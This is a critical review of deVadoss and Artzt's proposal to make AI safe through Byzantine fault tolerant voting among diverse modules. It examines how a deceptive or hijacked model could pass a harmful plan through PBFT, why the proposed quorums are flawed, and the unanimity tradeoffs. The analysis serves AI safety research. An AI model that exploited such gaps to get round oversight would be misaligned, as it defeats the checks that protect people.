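deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building safety-critical AI from 3f+1 modules that vote with a protocol such as PBFT. The modules should differ in their architecture, training data and hardware, and ideally come from different vendors. The argument is that developers cannot yet guarantee that any single model is safe, so a system should be able to survive a model that is defective, hijacked or deceptive. deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments. Their main precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four flight computers lost agreement in 2008 although none of them was faulty.

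The proposal's strength is that nobody needs to know which module is bad. If an attacker hijacks one of four modules and it orders a dangerous action, the system does not carry out the order unless other modules independently support it. This protection works when the modules choose from a short list of actions, as deVadoss and Artzt recommend.

However, PBFT does not provide this protection by itself. Its backups check that they have all received the same plan, not whether the plan is wise, so a faulty leader can send everyone the same harmful plan without breaking the protocol. Safety depends on the test each module applies before it votes, which the proposal leaves mostly unspecified. The proposal also suggests that a system with five modules, one of them possibly faulty, could act once three approve. But two groups of three may share only the faulty module, so two conflicting commands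 could both pass. Without a trusted vote counter, the system needs four approvals. With one, three modules would be enough in total, but the counter would be a single point of failure.

In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four modules in a self-driving car identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while a fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which they present as the correct result, but if the fifth module is right, the car hits somebody. They acknowledge elsewhere that majority rules can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. If the car braked on two votes, one faulty module could neither stop it nor prevent a stop. But the votes look the same whether a lone dissenting module is right or faulty, so any threshold that protects against a faulty module will sometimes ignore a correct one.

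The same problem affects deVadoss and Artzt's suggestion that a supervisor should flag or restart modules that often disagree with the rest. In a deliberately diverse group, the module that disagrees most may be the one without the flaw the others share. They accept that modules with a common flaw could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and say that voting should complement work on giving each model the right objective. They propose diversity to deal with shared flaws, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

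They also concede that tolerating one fault can take four times the computation, and that PBFT works well only up to perhaps tens of nodes. Both problems matter less if the system votes only on critical decisions, as they recommend. For extremely sensitive actions, they suggest requiring unanimity. With four modules, this would block a harmful action even if three were corrupt, but it would also let one faulty module block every such action. That may be acceptable for a large bank transfer, which can wait for a person to investigate, but not for applying the brakes.
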